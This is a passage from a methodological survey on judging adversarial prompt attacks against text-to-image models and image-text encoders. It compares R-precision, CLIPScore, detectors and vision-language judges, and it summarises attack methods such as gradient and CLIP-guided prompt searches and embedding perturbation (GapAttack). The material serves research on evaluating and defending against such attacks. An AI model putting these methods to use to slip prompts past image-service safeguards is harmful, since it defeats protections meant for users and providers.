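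StackGAN also scored higher than the photographs in the first column, even though it is older than the AttnGAN encoders and so can't have been trained with them. Background colour could explain this, since a snowy caption can produce a white picture without any reward from the encoders. However, Dinh and colleagues report a CLIP-based R-precision of 9.1% for StackGAN elsewhere in the paper. A smaller sample of captions can't account for a difference this large, so the StackGAN figures are unreliable.

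Dinh and colleagues found the same problem of shared tools in SOA, because CPGAN uses YOLOv3, the detector used to compute SOA. YOLOv3 detected the named object in 77.0% of CPGAN's images (class average), compared with 75.0% of photographs. With a different detector, Mask R-CNN, the photographs scored higher, at 90.0% to 82.3%. Switching to Mask R-CNN also raised AttnGAN's score from 25.9% to 47.3%, so SOA figures from different detectors are not comparable.

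TISE also adds tests for things that R-precision tends to miss. One compares the number of objects in the image with the number in the caption. Another, positional alignment, creates a hard distractor by replacing a position word in the caption with its opposite, so "a man in front of the car" becomes "a man behind the car". CLIP then has to pick the right caption.

In the published results for position, all ten generators scored between 33% and 49%, although guessing between two candidates would give 50%. A later paper that reused the code describes several wrong captions per image instead of one, which would lower the chance level. The photographs score exactly 100%, which looks like an assumed maximum rather than a measurement, because CLIP is weak on relations between objects.

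### When CLIP is part of the generator

GANs of that period did not use CLIP, so CLIP was a fairly independent retrieval model for evaluating them. CLIP is less independent of Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt.

In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) tried to improve Stable Diffusion 1.4 with better training captions. Its original captions came from web pages and often said little about the picture. The caption for one photograph of a motorcycle on a black background also mentioned bedroom furniture. The researchers used a captioning model to write new captions for 10 million pictures, then trained Stable Diffusion further on them. As a control, they trained another copy for just as long on the same pictures with the original captions. They measured R-precision with TISE's CLIP-based version, and human raters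 marked which images both followed the prompt and had no major deformities.

| Images | R-precision, CLIP | Accepted by raters | Named object found (SOA-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.78% | 29.25% | 78.9% |
| Further training, original captions | 91.32% | 33.4% | 79.0% |
| Further training, new captions | 93.80% | 48.06% | 84.3% |
| Photographs | 83.54% | – | 90.0% |

The new captions raised R-precision by only one point, from 92.78% to 93.8%, but the share of images that raters accepted rose from 29.25% to 48.06%. R-precision rose so little partly because it was already close to its maximum. The difference is less extreme when measured by failures, since the share of images that failed the R-precision test fell by 14% and the share that raters rejected fell by 27%. In the control, R-precision fell slightly while raters accepted more images.

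The comparison isn't exact. The raters saw images from a model with four times as much extra training as the one in the automatic tests, although Segalis and colleagues say the automatic measures improved little after that point. The raters also rejected deformed images, which R-precision ignores. Still, R-precision was above 90% while raters rejected most of the images, so a high score doesn't mean that an image is right in every detail.

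Stable Diffusion's images also score 8 to 10 points higher than the photographs, repeating the anomaly from the GAN tests. Segalis and colleagues warn that CLIP favours images from Stable Diffusion because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its text encoder. They did not test this, and there is another possible explanation. A photograph exists before its caption and usually contains things that the caption leaves out, whereas a generator starts from the caption and may add little else. A generated image could therefore match its caption better than a photograph does, even if CLIP had no bias. One could separate the two explanations by using both CLIP and an unrelated retrieval model to score images from Stable Diffusion and from a generator that does not use CLIP. Although the photographs scored lower, the detector found the named objects in them more often.

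### Mismatched pairs and hard distractors in 2026

R-precision leaves out the similarity scores behind its ranking, but those scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*, provide one by also scoring mismatched texts and images. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to illustrate 75 official reports of accidents in US road construction, for use in safety training. They then used CLIP to compare each report with the four images made from it and with the 296 images made from the other reports.

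The 22,200 mismatched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.178, and the 300 matched pairs averaged 0.243. Unrelated pairs score well above zero partly because CLIP's two encoders place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. The difference of 0.065 is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the mismatched scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random mismatched pair will score higher than a random matched pair about 14% of the time. A matched image can therefore usually be distinguished from a mismatched one, but a single score such as 0.2 is weak evidence either way.

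Neece and colleagues also ranked all 300 images for each report, the reverse of the usual R-precision test. One of the four correct images ranked first for 46.7% of the reports, compared with 1.3% by chance. This test is harder than one with random MS-COCO captions, because the wrong images also showed road construction accidents. CLIP also received only a shortened version of each report, because it accepts at most 77 tokens.

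Experts in construction safety judged whether the images showed the right accident, and 62% of their ratings for images made in a single step were positive. An image can have the right workers, machines and road, and be easy to match with its report, but still show the wrong event. The 62% figure is uncertain because two of the six experts did 84% of the rating and agreement between raters on this question was only fair.

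Li (2026), in *Golden RPG*, used hard distractors directly, pairing each prompt with a copy in which two attribute words are swapped, such as "a green banana and a red suitcase" and "a red banana and a green suitcase". An image passes if CLIP gives the correct version the higher similarity. On prompts about textures and shapes, six image-generation methods got similar results. On prompts about spatial relations, all six scored exactly 0.5, the chance level. Li explains that these prompts rarely contain colour words to swap, so the test had nothing to measure. Evaluators who build distractors automatically therefore have to check that they differ in meaning from the original prompts. The study is weak evidence about the generation methods, since it tested only 50 prompts per category and some of its other results are preliminary or estimated from partial runs.

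### Judging an attack

The risk of overfitting to the retrieval model is even greater for an attack than for a GAN. A GAN adjusts gradually to the encoders used to train it, whereas an automatic search can try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score, even if the encoder scored it highly by mistake.

Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a clock and tries 100 prompts, using CLIP to check the results. None of the pictures shows a clock. If CLIP wrongly accepts 5% of clockless pictures, it will accept at least one of the 100 more than 99% of the time. If the evaluator also uses CLIP, the attack will almost always seem to work. A second retrieval model that also accepts 5% of clockless pictures, but whose mistakes are independent of CLIP's, would accept only 5% of the pictures CLIP wrongly accepted. If it shares half of CLIP's mistakes, it would accept about half of them.

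An attack tuned on one encoder should therefore be scored with another. Zhang, Liu and Wang used CLIP both to guide their gradient search and to score its results. In RIATIG, Liu and colleagues searched with CLIP but scored the results with ViLT, where a prompt that exploits a quirk of CLIP would often fail.

Using ViLT doesn't remove weaknesses that the two models share. Both learned mostly by telling matching image-text pairs from random mismatches, which trains a model to recognise the general scene but gives it less practice with captions that differ in a single object. RIATIG's search also compared whole images, so a prompt could score higher for producing the right background. If the target description is "a clock in a blue sky", it might rank first for a picture of a blue sky with something round in it, because the other captions are random ones about kitchens and giraffes. Liu and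 colleagues' published examples show recognisable targets, but we can't tell from their R-precision how many of the other pictures do.

An evaluator could check this by adding distractors such as "a kite in a blue sky" and "an empty blue sky". Running the same test on ordinary pictures of clocks would show whether the retrieval model can tell these captions apart. The evaluator could also score pictures made from the attack's starting prompts. If the target description often ranks first for those pictures too, the distractors are too easy.

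Easy distractors have the opposite effect on the results of an untargeted attack, which counts as successful when the original description no longer ranks first. If the attack removes the bus from "a bus on a wet road" but leaves the wet road, the original description may still rank above 99 random captions. The attack would then count as a failure even though it removed the bus.

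## Other ways to judge whether an attack worked

R-precision measures only whether the target description fits an image better than the other candidate texts do. Other methods measure different things, so their results for the same image can differ from R-precision's and from one another's.

Suppose an attacker wants "a clock on a brick wall" and writes a prompt that reads like a request for a bus in front of a brick wall. The model draws the bus and the wall, but with a large clock on the side of the bus. The results in this table are invented:

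| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R-precision, 99 random distractors | Does the target description fit better than the other texts? | Yes |
| R-precision, with "a bus by a brick wall" added | Does the target description fit better than the other texts? | No |
| CLIPScore | How similar are the image and the target description? | 0.65 |
| Object detector | Is there a clock? | Yes |
| Vision-language model | Does the image show a clock on a brick wall? | No |
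| Person who sees the typed prompt | Does the image show what the prompt asks for? | Yes |

All six results can be correct. The attack succeeded if the attacker only wanted a clock somewhere in the picture, but it failed if the attacker wanted the bus gone. The evaluator has to decide what counts as success before choosing a method.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed a measure for captions that software writes for photographs. Researchers now also use it on generated images. With $c$ for CLIP's embedding of the text and $v$ for its embedding of the image,

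$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine similarity between an image and a caption, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. Many attack studies instead report the cosine similarity itself, or multiply it by 100, and still call the result a CLIP score. The same image could therefore have a score of 0.26, 26 or 0.65.

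Unlike R-precision, CLIPScore doesn't depend on the choice of distractors, and it measures how far an attack moved the image towards or away from a description. But to judge whether the attack worked, you have to choose a threshold score.

CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on photographs with two captions, one correct and one with a noun replaced, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIPScore is much worse at reproducing finer judgements. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists a rank correlation of only 0.17 between CLIPScore and people's ratings on GenAI-Bench, a collection of 9,600 image-prompt pairs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

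### The same words in a different order

A harder test than replacing a noun is to keep the caption's words and change who does what, as in "a kid flying a kite behind a cat" and "a cat flying a kite behind a kid". In *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 11,479 such pairs, called Winoground-T2I, covering 20 categories that include colour, size, action and direction.

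They generated one image from each sentence in 100 of the pairs. A metric passed if each sentence scored higher with its own image than with the other sentence's image. Random scores would pass 25% of the time. A metric that ignored word order would never pass, because it would give both sentences the same score for any image, so the same image would score higher with both.

The table shows the results for images from Stable Diffusion XL. ImageReward is a model trained on human preferences. TIFA and DSG split the prompt into questions and have a vision model answer them, and VPEval also uses tools such as object detectors. The last column gives separate rank correlations for the original sentences and the reordered ones.

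| Metric | Pairs told apart | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 8% | 0.17 and 0.18 |
| ImageReward | 13% | 0.35 and 0.34 |
| TIFA | 52% | 0.25 and 0.17 |
| DSG | 65% | 0.39 and 0.40 |
| VPEval | 84% | 0.02 and 0.03 |

CLIPScore's 8% is unsurprising for a metric that mostly ignores word order. VPEval distinguished the most pairs, but its scores barely correlated with people's ratings, so doing well on this test doesn't make a metric reliable. Zhu and colleagues chose DSG for their own comparison of image models. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the researchers tested each metric on the pairs it had scored fairly highly.

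Newer vision-language models do much better. Ramos and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on the original Winoground, a set of 400 caption pairs with images that match them. Qwen3.5-27B, answering one yes-or-no question about each caption and image, passed 82.8% of the time. A model like this could usually distinguish an image of a clock on a bus from one of a clock on a wall.

### Classifiers and object detectors

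A classifier or detector looks for kinds of content that its developers chose in advance, so it suits an attack with a short list of targets. Semantic Object Accuracy works this way. GenEval, a popular 2023 benchmark for image models, adds simple rules to a detector. It compares the objects' positions to check "left of" or "above", and it uses CLIP to check colours.

Detectors can become less accurate as image models change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human labels for images from eight models and compared them with GenEval's automatic scores.

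| Image model | Correct according to GenEval | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's detector was trained on MS-COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It can miss a table that a newer model generates differently. In an attack study, such misses would understate the success of a targeted attack, because some of the clocks it produced would go uncounted, and overstate the success of an untargeted attack, because every missed bus would count as a success.

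*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. This is weaker evidence than the human labels, since GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too.

### Questions about the image

A vision-language model can answer questions about anything visible in an image, not just objects on a fixed list. The simplest method, VQAScore, uses the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. TIFA uses several questions and measures the share that the model answers as expected.

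Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which asks one question for each part of the prompt and averages the probabilities of the expected answers. For "three red clocks", suppose the model gives 0.9 for clocks, 0.9 for red and 0.1 for three. The ordinary average is 0.63, which reflects that most of the prompt is right. The geometric mean is

$$(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.43,$$

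which is lower because one failed part makes the whole picture wrong. On prompts of this kind, a correct image got a higher score than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time with the geometric mean, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA. All three used the same vision-language model. The differences are small, and Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for these prompts.

Asking separate questions about an image can reveal that an attack partly succeeded. In the example at the start, the evaluator would learn that there is a clock, that it isn't on the wall, and that the bus is still there. But the evaluator has to know the right answer to each question. Many methods always count "yes" as the right answer, which fails for a description such as "a street with no bus".

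Ramos and colleagues tested this on captions that say what is absent. Choosing the right caption out of four, Soft-TIFA's scoring rule was correct 19.1% of the time, worse than guessing. They replaced it with a rule that puts the same question to the model twice, once about the image and once about the text alone, and measures whether the answers agree:

$$a = p_{\text{image}}\,p_{\text{text}} + \bar p_{\text{image}}\,\bar p_{\text{text}},$$

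where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $\bar p$ the probability of "no". If the question is "Is there a bus?", the text might give "yes" a probability of 0.02 and the image 0.05. If "no" takes up the rest, $a$ is 0.93, while a rule that expects "yes" would give 0.05. The new rule was correct 88.3% of the time. VQAScore reached 84.7% without it, because its single question contains the "no". An evaluator who tests attacks that remove objects should check how the judge handles absence.

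### How well automatic judges agree with people

People can judge an image directly, but their answers depend on the question. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether each image matched its prompt and whether it was well drawn, so that raters would not mark down a correct picture for being badly drawn.

Shahgir and colleagues, whose search swapped one object for another, compared several automatic ways of judging success with human ratings before choosing one. Three volunteers looked at 200 images, each shown with the original sentence and the target sentence, and ticked one, both or neither, depending on which matched. An image counted as a success only if it matched the target alone, so a picture with both the original backpack and the intended cabin was a failure. The researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The volunteers agreed well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.66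 and 0.78 for each pair of raters (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

| Judge | Agreement on target, original or other | Agreement on success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 79% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76% | 83% |
| CLIP | 62% | 70% |
| CLIP, higher-resolution version | 60% | 68% |

Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP for the rest of the study because it agreed best with the raters. On whether an attack succeeded or failed, it matched the raters on about six more images than LLaVA-1.5, a gap that could be chance, but on about 32 more than CLIP, even though they gave CLIP the pass mark that produced its best result.

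InstructBLIP still misjudged about one image in seven. Shahgir and colleagues count an attack as successful only if most of its five images match the target, which helps if the errors are independent. With a 14% chance of error per image, InstructBLIP would misjudge three or more of the five only about 2% of the time. But images from the same prompt often look alike, so it may make the same mistake on all of them.

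Later studies find moderate to strong agreement between newer vision-language models and people:

- Ramos and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.63 on GenAI-Bench for VQAScore with a small 2025 model, and 0.72 for their own method with a larger, newer one.
- *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports 0.70 for how well an image fits its prompt, about as high as the agreement between people. Its judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text.
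- *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash on 500 images. The raters worked from the same checklist and scoring guide as the model, which probably raised the agreement. It was lower for images in which exact lettering mattered.

Models and people agreed much less in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), which compared how strongly two images expressed a value. A majority of people called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, but a majority of three vision-language models did so in only 5. The models agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.55) more than with people (0.12 to 0.30), so a unanimous vote by several models is weaker evidence than it looks. People also agreed only moderately among themselves on this task, which is more subjective than checking whether an image contains a clock.

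Vision-language models also become less reliable as judges over time. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less with people on images from generators released after the judge model. Soft-TIFA seemed to be less affected.

### When the judge resembles the search

Average agreement with people can hide the problem described earlier, that an automatic search may keep images that fooled its own scoring model.

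In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured this effect in ordinary image generation by comparing two methods. One took a single image from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with a detector-based reward. The other drew 16 images from the original model and had a vision-language model pick the best. People and two automatic judges then scored the results for 398 prompts.

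| Judge | Best of 16 correct | Single image from the trained model correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | -5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | -10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Each automatic judge was biased towards the method that used a similar model. The detector accepted 89.7% of the correct images from the trained model but only 78.9% of the correct picked images. The vision-language judge accepted 95.0% of the correct images from each method, but it also accepted 34.7% of the incorrect picked images, compared with 18.8% of the incorrect ones from the trained model. Bhatnagar explains that another vision-language model had ranked each picked image above 15 others, so the incorrect ones tended to contain errors that such models miss.

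Two other vision-language models, one from a different family and one four times as large, also accepted the incorrect picks. An attack study that uses such a model in its search should therefore have people check a sample of the images it counts as successes.

### Whether a close embedding predicts success

Some attack studies also report how close they brought an embedding to the target, but what matters is whether the later picture changes.

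In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) altered photographs instead of prompts. They changed a photograph's pixels slightly to move its embedding towards that of a text naming a different object, then passed the new embedding to several systems that use the same encoder. For captions and generated images, the attack succeeded if CLIP ranked the target object among the ten best matches for the output out of 1,000 object classes, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. For retrieval, the top result had to show the target.

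The table gives results for 100 photographs, using the ImageBind encoder and a search whose only objective was to increase the cosine similarity to the target.

| Cosine similarity to the target | Captions | Retrieval | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 14% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 44% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 62% | 81% |

A closer embedding predicted more success in image generation, at least in this range. Retrieval also improved up to a similarity of 0.8, where it reached 63%, then fell to 57% at 0.9. Captioning stopped improving after 0.6. With 100 photographs, both declines could be due to chance, and some photographs never reached the highest similarities.

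There is better evidence that similarity is an incomplete measure of an attack's success. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so an image embedding can approach the target text either while staying near other images or by moving into the text region. GapAttack favours embeddings that stay near other images. On 350 photographs with a version of CLIP, it raised the best captioning success from 44.0% to 57.4%. The searches with and without GapAttack both fooled a classifier every time, so the classifier's results did not show this difference.

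The best position also depends on the task. With ImageBind at a similarity of 0.7, GapAttack raised image generation success from 81% to 90%, but retrieval success fell from 62% to 53%. The small sample makes these differences less certain.

The experiments don't directly test adversarial prompts, and their image generator worked from one embedding of a whole photograph, whereas Stable Diffusion receives an embedding for each token. But the results give a reason not to treat high similarity as proof that an attack worked, so an evaluator still has to generate the images and look at them.

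### Why success rates from different papers rarely compare

An attack success rate depends on how many images the researchers generate from each prompt and how many of them must succeed. Suppose every image has a 30% chance of showing the target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four images shows it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 = 1 - 0.24 = 0.76.$$

Other rules give very different results for the same attack:

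| Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One image, which must show the target | 30% |
| At least one of four | 76% |
| At least one of ten | 97% |
| At least three of five | 16% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Shahgir and colleagues required an attack to succeed in three of five images, while Zhang, Liu and Wang seem to have required only one of ten. Because these thresholds differ, their respective success rates of 26.4% and 44.8% don't show which attack is stronger.

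The formula can't convert one paper's rate into another's, because prompts differ in how often they work. If 30% of prompts always work and the rest never do, the average success rate per image is 30%, and so is the share of prompts that work in at least one of four images. With other mixes of prompts, the same per-image average can give a share as high as 76%.

Real results can be far from what independence predicts. In Zhang, Liu and Wang's test with replaced words, 25.7% of all images showed the target. If each image had independently had that chance, 95% of cases would have had at least one success in ten images, but only 44.8% did. Bhatnagar found the same pattern without any attack. A single image from the original model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts. If each image had independently had that chance of being correct, at least one of 16 would have been correct for more than 99.9%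 of prompts, but this happened for only 75.6%.

The judge also changes the rate. If the true rate is $\theta$, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of the real successes and a share $f$ of the failures, the reported rate is

$$s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With the error rates that Bhatnagar measured on picked images, a true success rate of 30% would be measured as 53% by the vision-language judge and 33% by the detector. Those error rates may not apply to attacks, but they show how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. A stricter threshold also lowers the measured rate. GapAttack requires the target to rank in the top ten, which is easier to satisfy than requiring it to rank first.

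Refusals add another source of disagreement. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts to turn a bus into a clock. The service refuses 40 of them, and the other 60 produce 30 clocks, 20 buses and 10 other pictures. The targeted success rate is 30% of all attempts or 50% of the images. For an untargeted attack, which only has to get rid of the bus, the rate can be any of these:

| Treatment of refusals | Untargeted success rate |
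|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 = 40% |
| Leave them out | 40/60 = 67% |
| Count them as successes | 80/100 = 80% |

Results also depend on the choice of targets, because some swaps are much easier than others, and on the number of prompts a search may try before an attempt counts as a failure. Benchmarks such as RT2I-Bench can remove many of these differences by running several attacks under the same rules.

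### What a study should report

A single success rate combines outcomes that have different causes and need different defences. A study should report at least these four separately:

| Outcome | What to report |
|---|---|
| Match to the target | The share of images that show the target, and the share before the attack |
| Match to the typed prompt | The share of images that still show what the prompt seems to ask for |
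| Harm | The share of images that violate a stated policy, whether or not they match either text |
| Refusal | The share of attempts that return no image, and which check blocked them if this is known |

The categories can overlap, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. A picture of a bus and a clock, for example, may match both the target and the typed prompt.

Readers also need to know the number of images per prompt, the number of attempts, the rule for success and the judge's exact question or threshold. The judge's error rates should come from human labels on images that the attack produced, by raters who do not know which method made each image. If the researchers publish the verdict for every image, including refusals, others can recalculate the success rate under a different rule.
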